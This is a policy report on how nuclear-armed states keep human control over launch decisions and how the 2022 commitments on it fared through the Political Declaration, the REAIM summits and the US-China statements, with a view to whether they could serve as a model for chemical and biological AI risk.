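# Human control over nuclear launch decisions, and whether the agreement on it can be copied for chemical and biological AI risk

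## What is human control over a nuclear launch, and where could AI enter?

Human control over nuclear weapons means that a responsible person has the power to make, refuse or stop a decision to use them. As far as outsiders can tell, people hold that power in all nine nuclear-armed states. Several of these states have publicly promised to keep it that way as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through their armed forces. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in a joint paper in 2022, as did Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping of China at a meeting in November 2024.

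The promise is short and covers a single decision. Because it is so narrow, it could be a model for agreements on other dangerous uses of AI, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Two treaties already ban these weapons outright. But the launch decision is in the middle of a long chain of sensors, computers, messages and crews, and most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis is elsewhere in that chain.

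### From the sensor to the launch

Specialists call the chain nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed nuclear decisions and have the forces carry them out. Outsiders know the American version best. It grew piece by piece from the 1950s and now has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and ordinary telephone lines. Its designers had to meet two competing demands. The forces must always be able to fire when the president orders it, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

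If another state fires missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track the missiles later in flight. A warning system then combines the reports and assesses whether an attack is under way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), that assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Officials call this dual phenomenology, and it guards against a false alarm from a single sensor.

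The president then joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the country's top military officer and other commanders, who describe the apparent attack and set out the options. An aide stays nearby with the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared strike plans. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters for US nuclear forces, to draw up another plan, according to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority. The U.S. Department of Defense, in its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, says the advisers should cover the military, diplomatic and legal consequences of nuclear use.

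If the president then decides to fire, he must prove who he is. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of launch procedures in all nine nuclear-armed states, describes a brief exchange in which an officer at the Pentagon sends a challenge and the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The exchange tests whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Staff turn the order into a message of reportedly about 150 characters that gives the chosen plan, the timing and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads.

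Launch crews check the message against sealed cards kept in a safe. Firing a land-based missile normally takes four people, two in each of two launch capsules, who turn keys at the same moment. On a submarine it takes the captain and three other officers. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch, which one leader or a small group holds, from the ability to carry it out, which many states deliberately spread over several people. Human control in practice includes both. Software could take over much of the ability to carry out a launch without changing who has the authority to order one.

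### Who may give the order

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In four of them, the public rules indicate that one person decides whether to launch nuclear weapons.

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. Officers are required to obey an order only if it is lawful, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Former officials disagree about whether the order passes through the secretary of defense. Lewis and Tertrais think the secretary has no veto either way.

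In the UK, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. Two officials, one civilian and one military, authenticate the order, and pairs of officers check it again at each stage down to the submarine. Each prime minister also writes a letter to every submarine commander with instructions to follow if the government has stopped communicating. Following the letter still carries out a human decision, but the prime minister may have made that decision years earlier.

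The French president has no formal duty to consult anyone. Lewis and Tertrais cite testimony that the head of his personal military staff enters a second code. They also describe a separate security chain, usually staffed by gendarmes, that verifies the order.

Paragraph 20 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) gives the launch decision to the president. In practice, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly prepare the permission together, and Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether the other two could block it.

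China's arrangements are the least clear of the five. Formal authority lies with the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. In 2019 Xi was the only civilian among its seven members, so Lewis and Tertrais concluded that the decision would probably be his alone. The Washington Times (2024) reported a similar finding from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank. Chinese leaders have traditionally cared more about preventing an unauthorised launch than about firing quickly. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, they put strict control ahead of the missile force's survival whenever the two conflicted.

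### The minutes available

According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. In a rough timeline, the first minutes would pass before satellites detected the launch, and radar confirmation, the assessment and the conference call would take more. After the president decides, the code exchange, the message and the crews' own procedures also take time before the first American missile can leave. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

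Taken literally, that estimate means the rest of the chain takes at least 20 of the 30 minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine would land in less time than that, so the president might have no time to decide unless the staff could shorten the other steps. Cortino and Murphy point out that hypersonic glide weapons, which are fast, manoeuvrable and harder to track, may leave even less time.

The deadline applies only to a state that wants to fire before the attack arrives. Strategists call this launch on warning, and American writers often use the related term launch under attack. The reasoning is that the enemy knows where missile silos and command centres are, so a government that waits may lose its weapons, the means of ordering their use, or both. One condition that permits nuclear use under Russia's published policy is reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the territory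 of Russia or its allies. China built its system to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, but it has been developing what Western analysts call an early warning counterstrike posture.

How much the United States needs this option is disputed. Its submarines at sea might well survive an attack and its bombers can leave their bases early, so a president could wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) treats the immediate decision as a rare exception and argues that most scenarios leave time to involve more people. Critics of prompt launch also point to the false warnings of the Cold War. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to delay and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. That reply seems fair about the formal options. But Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed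 for speed and decisiveness", and a president who has been told that the silos will be destroyed in twelve minutes is still under pressure to decide quickly.

This is the main reason automation appeals to the people who run these systems. A program that confirms an attack two minutes sooner could give the president two more minutes to think.

### In the loop and on the loop

An automated system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, because they hesitate or their telephone line has gone dead, only the system with a human on the loop goes ahead.

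American policy uses the first phrase, "human in the loop", broadly. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning and advice that come before the decision. But the commitment does not specify how much a person must do at that stage, so an analyst who examines the radar tracks and an analyst who clicks "confirm" on a computer's summary are both, in some sense, in the loop.

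### What software does already, and what AI could add

Computers entered this chain in the 1950s, when one of the first computer networks linked American air defence centres. Most of the existing automation that Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* is an older kind of software that applies conditions engineers wrote in advance. For example, a program raises an alert if a heat signature exceeds a set value. Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, instead derives patterns from examples. This lets it handle messier data, but its makers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer or how it will treat a case unlike those examples.

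The table compares the two for each link. It draws mainly on Saltini and colleagues, and the right-hand column mostly covers possible uses.

| Link | Rule-based automation | What machine learning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raises an alert when heat or trajectory passes a preset threshold | Find unusual patterns in sensor data faster |
| Assessment | Calculates trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target | Merge satellite, radar and intelligence data; tell warheads from decoys |
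| Advice | Tracks the readiness of forces; displays options and their consequences | Recommend courses of action; generate and re-rank strike options as intelligence changes |
| Decision | None: a person decides | No known government proposal |
| Authentication and transmission | Composes the coded message once a person has decided | Find routes for messages through damaged or jammed networks |
| Execution | Blocks a launch that lacks the right codes | Replace crew checks in principle; US policy since the defence act for 2025 points the other way |

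Some of the older automation exists to prevent a launch. Two scholars quoted by Lewis and Tertrais say that China's system automatically aborts a launch if any step fails verification. So whether automation weakens human control depends on whether it makes a launch more or less likely when something goes wrong.

It is hard to establish how much machine learning NC3 already uses. The best public evidence is what officials say they plan to do. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising the system and would be used to process data, share it with allies and support decisions. He also said that human judgement would remain the final authority. There is money for such changes, as the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of maintaining and modernising American NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034.

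Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that integration has begun, but their evidence is thinner. They cite OpenAI's partnership with three US nuclear weapons laboratories and Anthropic's work with the government to evaluate one of its models in the nuclear domain. Those laboratories do research and do not operate the warning network, and testing a model for nuclear risks is different from installing it in a command post. They also expect AI in a naval data link whose manufacturer does not mention AI. They acknowledge that much of the field is classified and that they had to infer from incomplete information.

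Their observation that many NC3 components also serve conventional forces does make gradual entry plausible. A navy might buy an AI tool to sort surveillance data for conventional operations, and its output may end up in a nuclear assessment without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command.

Specialists disagree about how merging sensor data affects safety. Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms in the American system. Richter and Tom (2026) worry about the same technique in China in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. They judge that the Chinese posture probably lacks dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an alarm with separate types of sensor, and that Beijing prefers technical remedies to political or regulatory safeguards that might slow its response.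 They add that Chinese optimism about AI's ability to tell real alarms from false ones works against separate confirmation. The two views are compatible. Merging the data may reduce errors overall, but once one program combines the satellite and radar data into a single answer, an official no longer has two independent reports to compare.

No government has publicly proposed letting AI decide on a launch. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China would maintain an automated retaliation system. According to Lewis and Tertrais, even the Soviet Perimeter system, a last resort in case the country's leadership was destroyed, left the order to officers. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching on its own, but that they have made no formal commitments to renounce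 such uses.

### A promise and a treaty duty

The statements on human control since 2022 are political commitments rather than treaties. A treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it, while a political commitment is a public promise by a government that creates no legal duty. A government that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation, and other states may respond in kind, but they cannot claim a breach of law. A new leader can also drop the promise without any procedure for withdrawal. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

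The NPT, by contrast, is a treaty. In force since 1970, it obliges most of its members never to acquire nuclear weapons and all of them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Its text does not mention AI. It matters here because its members normally meet every five years in a Review Conference, where they examine how the treaty is working and try to agree on a final document. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their joint statement at the 2022 conference in a working paper, which any member can submit and which commits only the states that put their names to it. A final document needs consensus, so a single objection can block it, and the 2026 conference ended without one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states do not take part in these conferences.

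A legally binding agreement can still lapse. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

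## What did France, the United Kingdom and the United States promise in 2022, and what became of the wording?

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Employment" is the military word for use. The promise appears in a list of steps to reduce nuclear risk in their three-page working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, dated 29 July 2022.

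The paper does not mention artificial intelligence. The sentence itself is a promise about people, so it would apply to an old rule-based program as much as to a machine-learning system. It is known as a promise about AI because of related documents. The British government had published a similar commitment in a strategy on military AI six weeks earlier, and in February 2023 American diplomats copied the sentence into a declaration on military AI.

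### A Western paper at a divided conference

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. By the time the NPT Review Conference opened in New York on 1 August, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had written their own working paper on how they were putting the January statement into practice. In its first paragraph they reaffirmed the statement, condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and called on Russia to end its dangerous nuclear rhetoric. Although the title refers to nuclear-weapon states in general, Russia could hardly have signed a paper that began this way.

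Paragraph 5 lists nine steps to reduce nuclear risk, and the sentence on human control is the seventh. In the fifth, the three governments say they maintain procedures to give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. In the sixth, they say they keep the weapons secure against accidents and unauthorised detonations. Time to decide is therefore a separate commitment from human control, and a government could keep a person in charge of every critical step while leaving that person only a few minutes to decide.

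The three governments introduced the list as elements of risk reduction "that the Review Conference could endorse". They were describing their own practice and also offering the wording to the other members. The conference in New York did not endorse it, because it closed without agreeing on a final document. The three governments also gave the sentence little publicity. Their ministers' opening-day statement, published by the UK Government as *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), refers to the working paper and repeats the criticism of Russia, but does not mention human control or AI.

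### How old the policy was

The sentence on human control begins "Consistent with long-standing policy". This plausibly describes how the three countries authorise a launch, but the published commitments are much more recent. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, was still recommending that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use. The Arms Control Association reports this in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet that collects such statements by country.

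The UK was the first of the three governments to publish, releasing the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) on 15 June. The Arms Control Association quotes its promise that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however the country uses AI in its strategic systems. The ministry also encouraged other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. British ministers have kept to the wording of the promise. According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, Lord Coaker repeated it almost word for word in the government's answer to a question about AI in nuclear systems.

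The British sentence has no equivalent of "informing". That part of the joint wording is probably American, since the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review also uses the phrase "critical to informing and executing". *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes the review's aim of giving the president "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". The joint working paper uses the same words, but refers to "leaders" instead of the president.

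American officials most likely wrote the sentence for their own review, and the three governments then adapted it for the working paper, replacing the president with "sovereign decisions" and "a human 'in the loop'" with "human control and involvement". The Pentagon published the review on 27 October 2022, three months after the working paper, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). But a classified version had gone to Congress in March, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*, thinks the invasion of Ukraine probably delayed the public one. Nobody outside government can confirm this order, because the classified text may have been different.

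The factsheet lists no separate French statement from 2022. In its national report for the 2026 Review Conference, France cited the joint commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. So France's public commitment seems to rest on the joint sentence, though the practice behind it is far older.

The promise was easy to give because it referred to long-standing policy. None of the three governments suggested that it would have to change a procedure or cancel a project. Such a promise can still be useful, because it makes an existing practice more awkward to abandon. But its value to the rest of the world depended on whether other nuclear-armed states would adopt it, and the United States soon tried to get more of them to do so.

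### The American declaration in February 2023

The United States put the 2022 wording into a list of guidelines for all armed forces that use AI, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The State Department released it on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague. This was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each REAIM summit has also produced its own document, so both the declaration and the summit documents are part of the history of the 2022 wording.

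| Document | Date | Wording on human control over nuclear use | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the NPT conference | July 2022 | "we will maintain" | France, the UK and the US |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | None in published accounts of it | 57 governments, including the US and China |
| Political Declaration, first version | February 2023 | "States should maintain" | The US alone |
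| Political Declaration, revised version | November 2023 | None | 54 states by March 2024, without China |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | "it is especially crucial to maintain" | About 60 states, including the US, without China |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | None | 35 states at the close, 45 later, without the US and China |

The first version of the Political Declaration had twelve guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine, listed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The second guideline was the sentence from the working paper with only its opening changed. The State Department had removed the reference to long-standing policy and replaced "we will maintain" with "States should maintain". The Washington Examiner, in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials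 say*, treated the guideline as one of the document's main proposals.

In 2022, three governments with nuclear weapons made a promise about their own conduct. The later wording is a rule for all "States", so many governments without nuclear weapons are also asked to support it. When one of them does, it takes a position on how other countries should decide to use nuclear weapons.

By the end of October 2023, the State Department had not announced any states' endorsements of the Political Declaration, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law. The nuclear sentence may have been an obstacle, but so may the United States' opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which many states wanted. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the declaration an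 attempt to undermine the effort towards such a treaty.

### What changed by November 2023

In November 2023 the State Department released a revised text. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it (Steene and Jenks, 2023, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). The number rose to 47 by 22 November (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and to 54 by March 2024, when the endorsing states held their first meeting and planned three working groups (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). Britain and France were among the endorsers, but China was not (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*).

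The February version had twelve guidelines, and the revised version has ten measures. Ten of the guidelines have recognisable successors among those measures, and another, on continuing to discuss the subject, moved to a separate list of commitments at the end. Only the sentence on nuclear weapons has no successor in the text.

Other wording also changed, becoming stricter in some places and weaker in others. The February text called for data sources and design procedures to be auditable, and the November text adds that they should be transparent to a country's defence personnel. Training must now reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the February text called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of military AI, while the corresponding measure now requires only "appropriate care". The November text also omits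 a passage on exports of military AI.

The revised text still covers AI in nuclear command. Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks, a law professor, explain that the measures apply regardless of what a system does or how large its potential effects are, and that "military AI capabilities" include software that supports the decisions of defence leaders at all levels. On that reading, an endorsing state that put machine learning into its missile warning network should have senior officials oversee the work, test the system rigorously and be able to switch it off if it went wrong. These safeguards are useful, and in some ways more practical than the sentence that was dropped, but a state could follow all of them without promising that a person will control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

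The only specific explanation for the sentence's removal comes from *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), an article by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Depp writes that many of the signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Many governments without nuclear weapons want to abolish them, and a rule on how to decide to use the weapons can look like an admission that using them is sometimes acceptable.

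Depp cites no official for this, and he gets at least one change wrong. He reports that the revision dropped the commitment to keep discussing how to put the measures into practice, but that commitment is in the closing list. Steene and Jenks, who were better placed to know, go through the November text measure by measure and do not mention the missing sentence.

His account fits the list of endorsers. The nuclear-armed states on it were the United States, Britain and France, which had all made the promise already. China and Russia were not part of the group, and India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed when Depp wrote. So if an endorsing state objected to the sentence, it was probably one without nuclear weapons. The State Department may also have removed the sentence on its own initiative, to make the text easier for everyone to sign. The text had no endorsers for months while it included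 the nuclear promise, and ended up with more than fifty after the promise was removed.

Depp did not think the loss would change American policy much, since the Nuclear Posture Review still contained the commitment. He wanted Washington to find another place for the sentence, preferably the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. He reasoned that a norm restrains very little if only the governments that already follow it agree to it, a criticism that also applies to the 2022 paper.

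### The sentence returns in Seoul

The first REAIM summit ended with a Call to Action. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* counts 57 governments that agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa stayed out. The Call invited states to develop national policies on military AI and to keep talking. Neither the survey nor *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, describes any provision on nuclear weapons in it. The commentary describes the Call as very broadly framed. So in the same week in The Hague, China could support a general text, but only the United States backed the one with the nuclear sentence.

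The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, brought the wording back. The fifth paragraph of its outcome document, the Blueprint for Action by REAIM (2024), repeats the 2022 wording from "human control and involvement" to "employment" without a change. However, the three governments had written "we will" in 2022, whereas the states endorsing the Blueprint agree only that it is "especially crucial" to maintain this control. The sentence does not identify who must maintain it, so a state can endorse the Blueprint without promising to do so itself.

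The drafters also added that all this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This clause lets a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons support human control over them in the meantime without appearing to accept the weapons. It addresses the objection that Depp had reported a few months earlier, which makes his account of the Political Declaration more believable. However, the clause is common in disarmament diplomacy and might have been included anyway.

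In the same paragraph, the endorsers also stress the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or to non-state actors such as terrorist groups. About 60 governments have therefore already endorsed a text that covers both subjects of this report in one paragraph, though in very general terms.

Nearly 100 countries took part in Seoul and nearly 60 endorsed the Blueprint at the time, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. RSIS later put the number of endorsers above 60. China attended but did not endorse. The Arms Control Association names four nuclear-armed states among the supporters: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan's endorsement was a gain because no nuclear-armed state beyond the original three had supported the wording before.

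RSIS saw the nuclear passage as one of three points in the Blueprint from which firmer norms could grow. It also found that the document had no guidance on how to carry it out, and no institution or money to support it. So nobody had to explain which actions counted as critical under the nuclear passage, or report on how people controlled them.

### The missing passage in A Coruña

After the first summit, the Dutch government set up a Global Commission on REAIM to develop ideas for later ones. In its final report of September 2025, the commission called for a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) lists this as one of its five core recommendations. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and its outcome moved in the opposite direction.

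The 28-paragraph Pathways to Action that REAIM published there does not contain the word "nuclear" or refer to weapons of mass destruction. It does address other extreme risks, since paragraph 11 asks states to anticipate AI advances up to artificial superintelligence. It also takes note of the commission's report, but singles out only its advice on responsible design, risk-based governance and oversight.

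Two passages come close to the subject. According to paragraph 12, decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, and the degree of human involvement should suit the context and the risks. This would cover software that advises a president in a nuclear crisis, but each state would decide how much involvement is appropriate. Paragraph 23 suggests that states consider crisis communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

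The only link between the Pathways and the Seoul wording is in paragraph 7, where the endorsing states say that they are building on the Call to Action and the Blueprint and want to put the principles in both into practice. A government could argue that this preserves the nuclear passage, because nothing in the new text withdraws it. But the whole purpose of the Pathways is to set out practical steps, and none of them is about nuclear command.

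No government that took part appears to have publicly explained the omission. RSIS analysts find it unsurprising, inferring that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They cite a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state either opposed or abstained on.

That explains well enough why the commission's binding agreement was left out of the text. It explains less convincingly why the older, non-binding sentence was dropped. The United States, Britain and France had written that sentence, and Pakistan had endorsed it in Seoul. If Britain, France and Pakistan, which all later endorsed the Pathways, had objected to any mention of human control, they would have contradicted their own published position.

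Another possible explanation is that the nuclear passage did not fit the Pathways, which is mostly about procedures such as testing, legal reviews, training and record-keeping. Its drafters also left out other specific subjects from the Blueprint, including cyber operations and electronic warfare. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) that no governance framework deals solely with AI and nuclear weapons, and that governments have discussed the subject only as part of wider efforts on AI or on nuclear arms. The sentence on human control has always been one line in a text about something else, so negotiators revising such a text can drop it without deciding against it.

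### Fewer endorsers, and no superpower

On the last day in A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and by July 2026 the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had grown to 45. It includes Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China. At least one of those two had endorsed every earlier REAIM document.

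Delegates gave Dawn's sources several reasons for hesitating. Relations between the United States and its European allies were tense, and some governments were unsure where they were heading. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. These reasons may explain why few states endorsed the text, but they do not explain the missing nuclear passage, which had already been removed from the text those states were considering.

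The American absence was part of what Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes as a rapid shift from global leadership on military AI under Biden to a more isolationist position under Donald Trump. The Political Declaration seems to have suffered too. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*, describes its training and assistance work as "previously done" and suggests that the REAIM countries take it over. The same article advises middle powers to continue with REAIM whether or not the United States and China take part. That may be sensible advice for most military uses of AI, but it is less promising for nuclear weapons, because those two countries have far larger arsenals than any country that endorsed the Pathways.

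Even so, the Trump administration maintained the commitment. In its national report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The wording is close to that of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review. Congress had already put a narrower version into the defence act for 2025. That version requires "positive human actions" when the armed forces execute a presidential decision, but does not cover the informing stage. A later administration could replace the report with its own, but only Congress could repeal the policy in the act.

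## What have the United States and China agreed, from Lima in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026?

The United States and China have agreed in writing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which covers the subject in a longer sentence. In 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

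In a television interview in November 2026, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a much broader agreement to keep people involved in every major military operation. No written statement from the meeting includes it, and the published Chinese accounts do not mention it.

### China's position before Lima

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk. American officials seem to have wanted a statement on nuclear weapons by then. The main public source on the negotiation is *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of Biden's national security adviser answering reporters' questions after the Lima meeting. When a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

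The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence*. The delegations discussed AI risks and global governance, but seem to have come with different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing security risks. Chinese officials saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before.

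A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its stance since it turned down the Seoul Blueprint two months earlier, and he declined to speak for the Chinese government. Beijing's stance may not have changed, because the two texts differ enough that a government could accept one and refuse the other. The Lima sentence covers only the nuclear decision itself, while the Seoul sentence also covers the warning and advice that come before it and the steps that carry it out.

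### What Biden and Xi affirmed

The White House reported in its readout, the summary a government publishes after a meeting, that both presidents had affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government included the same point in its readout. Each side writes its own readout and can leave out whatever it dislikes, so a point that appears in both is good evidence of a real agreement.

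The sentence does not mention AI, but the White House put it in a paragraph about AI. The sentence before it is about addressing the risks of AI systems. In the sentence after it, the leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That phrase applies to every kind of weapon, but it is so vague that a government could use it to defend almost any project.

The Lima statement is also weaker than the 2022 working paper, because Biden and Xi only affirmed the need to maintain human control, whereas the working paper says "we will maintain" it. The Lima statement also leaves out the words "informing and executing", so China has not promised anything about how much AI it will use in its warning systems or in the advice its leaders receive.

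Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. His longer-term concern was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, so he considered a simple statement about human control "a good place to start". He distinguished the Lima statement, which was about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which deals with the number of weapons and where they are. He would not predict any further steps.

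### Why China agreed in November 2024

Xi and his officials do not appear to have explained their decision, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the circumstances.

The sentence required very little of China. If Sullivan was right that nobody was about to hand over control, neither government had to cancel anything. The promise was also close to China's existing practice of putting strict control ahead of speed, and it brought no inspections or duty to report. This explains why China could agree, but not why it did so in Lima, because the same sentence would have required just as little at Woodside a year earlier.

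Biden's position had changed. He had left the presidential race in July 2024, Trump had won the election on 5 November, and this was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. Biden stressed that the two months until the handover should be stable. Xi may have wanted to end the relationship on good terms, or to leave something in writing that the next administration would inherit. He may also have thought that a promise to a departing president would lead to few demands for follow-up.

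The evidence for all of this is little more than the dates. The reporters assumed that officials had negotiated the sentence before the leaders met, and Sullivan did not correct them. If most of the negotiating took place before the US election on 5 November, the Chinese negotiators knew that Biden was leaving but not who would replace him.

Xi also cares about China's standing as a responsible power, and the evidence for this is somewhat better. A reporter at the briefing noted that Xi had presented himself as a defender of multilateralism hours before the meeting. The two countries had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations that year. In September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

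A wish for standing does not fully explain why China stayed out of the Seoul text, since endorsing it would also have looked responsible. The format may explain the difference, because China was one of two governments behind the Lima statement and would have been one of about sixty behind the Seoul text. A bilateral statement also served Chinese officials' aim, according to Geopolitechs, of steadying relations with Washington. The Lima sentence required little of China, which most likely accepted it because the setting treated China as an equal. The change of president may have affected the timing.

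### Talks on AI under Trump

In Lima, Sullivan was asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said. The official talks on AI then lapsed. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report about talks planned for September, which would be the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, then eighteen months old.

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the leaders had agreed to restart the talks. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the following week that they would "launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

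The immediate reason for the talks was concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and had little to do with nuclear weapons. Just before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that the newest AI models had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Carnegie considered scepticism about official US–China talks on AI "appropriate", but thought Trump was right to raise the subject.

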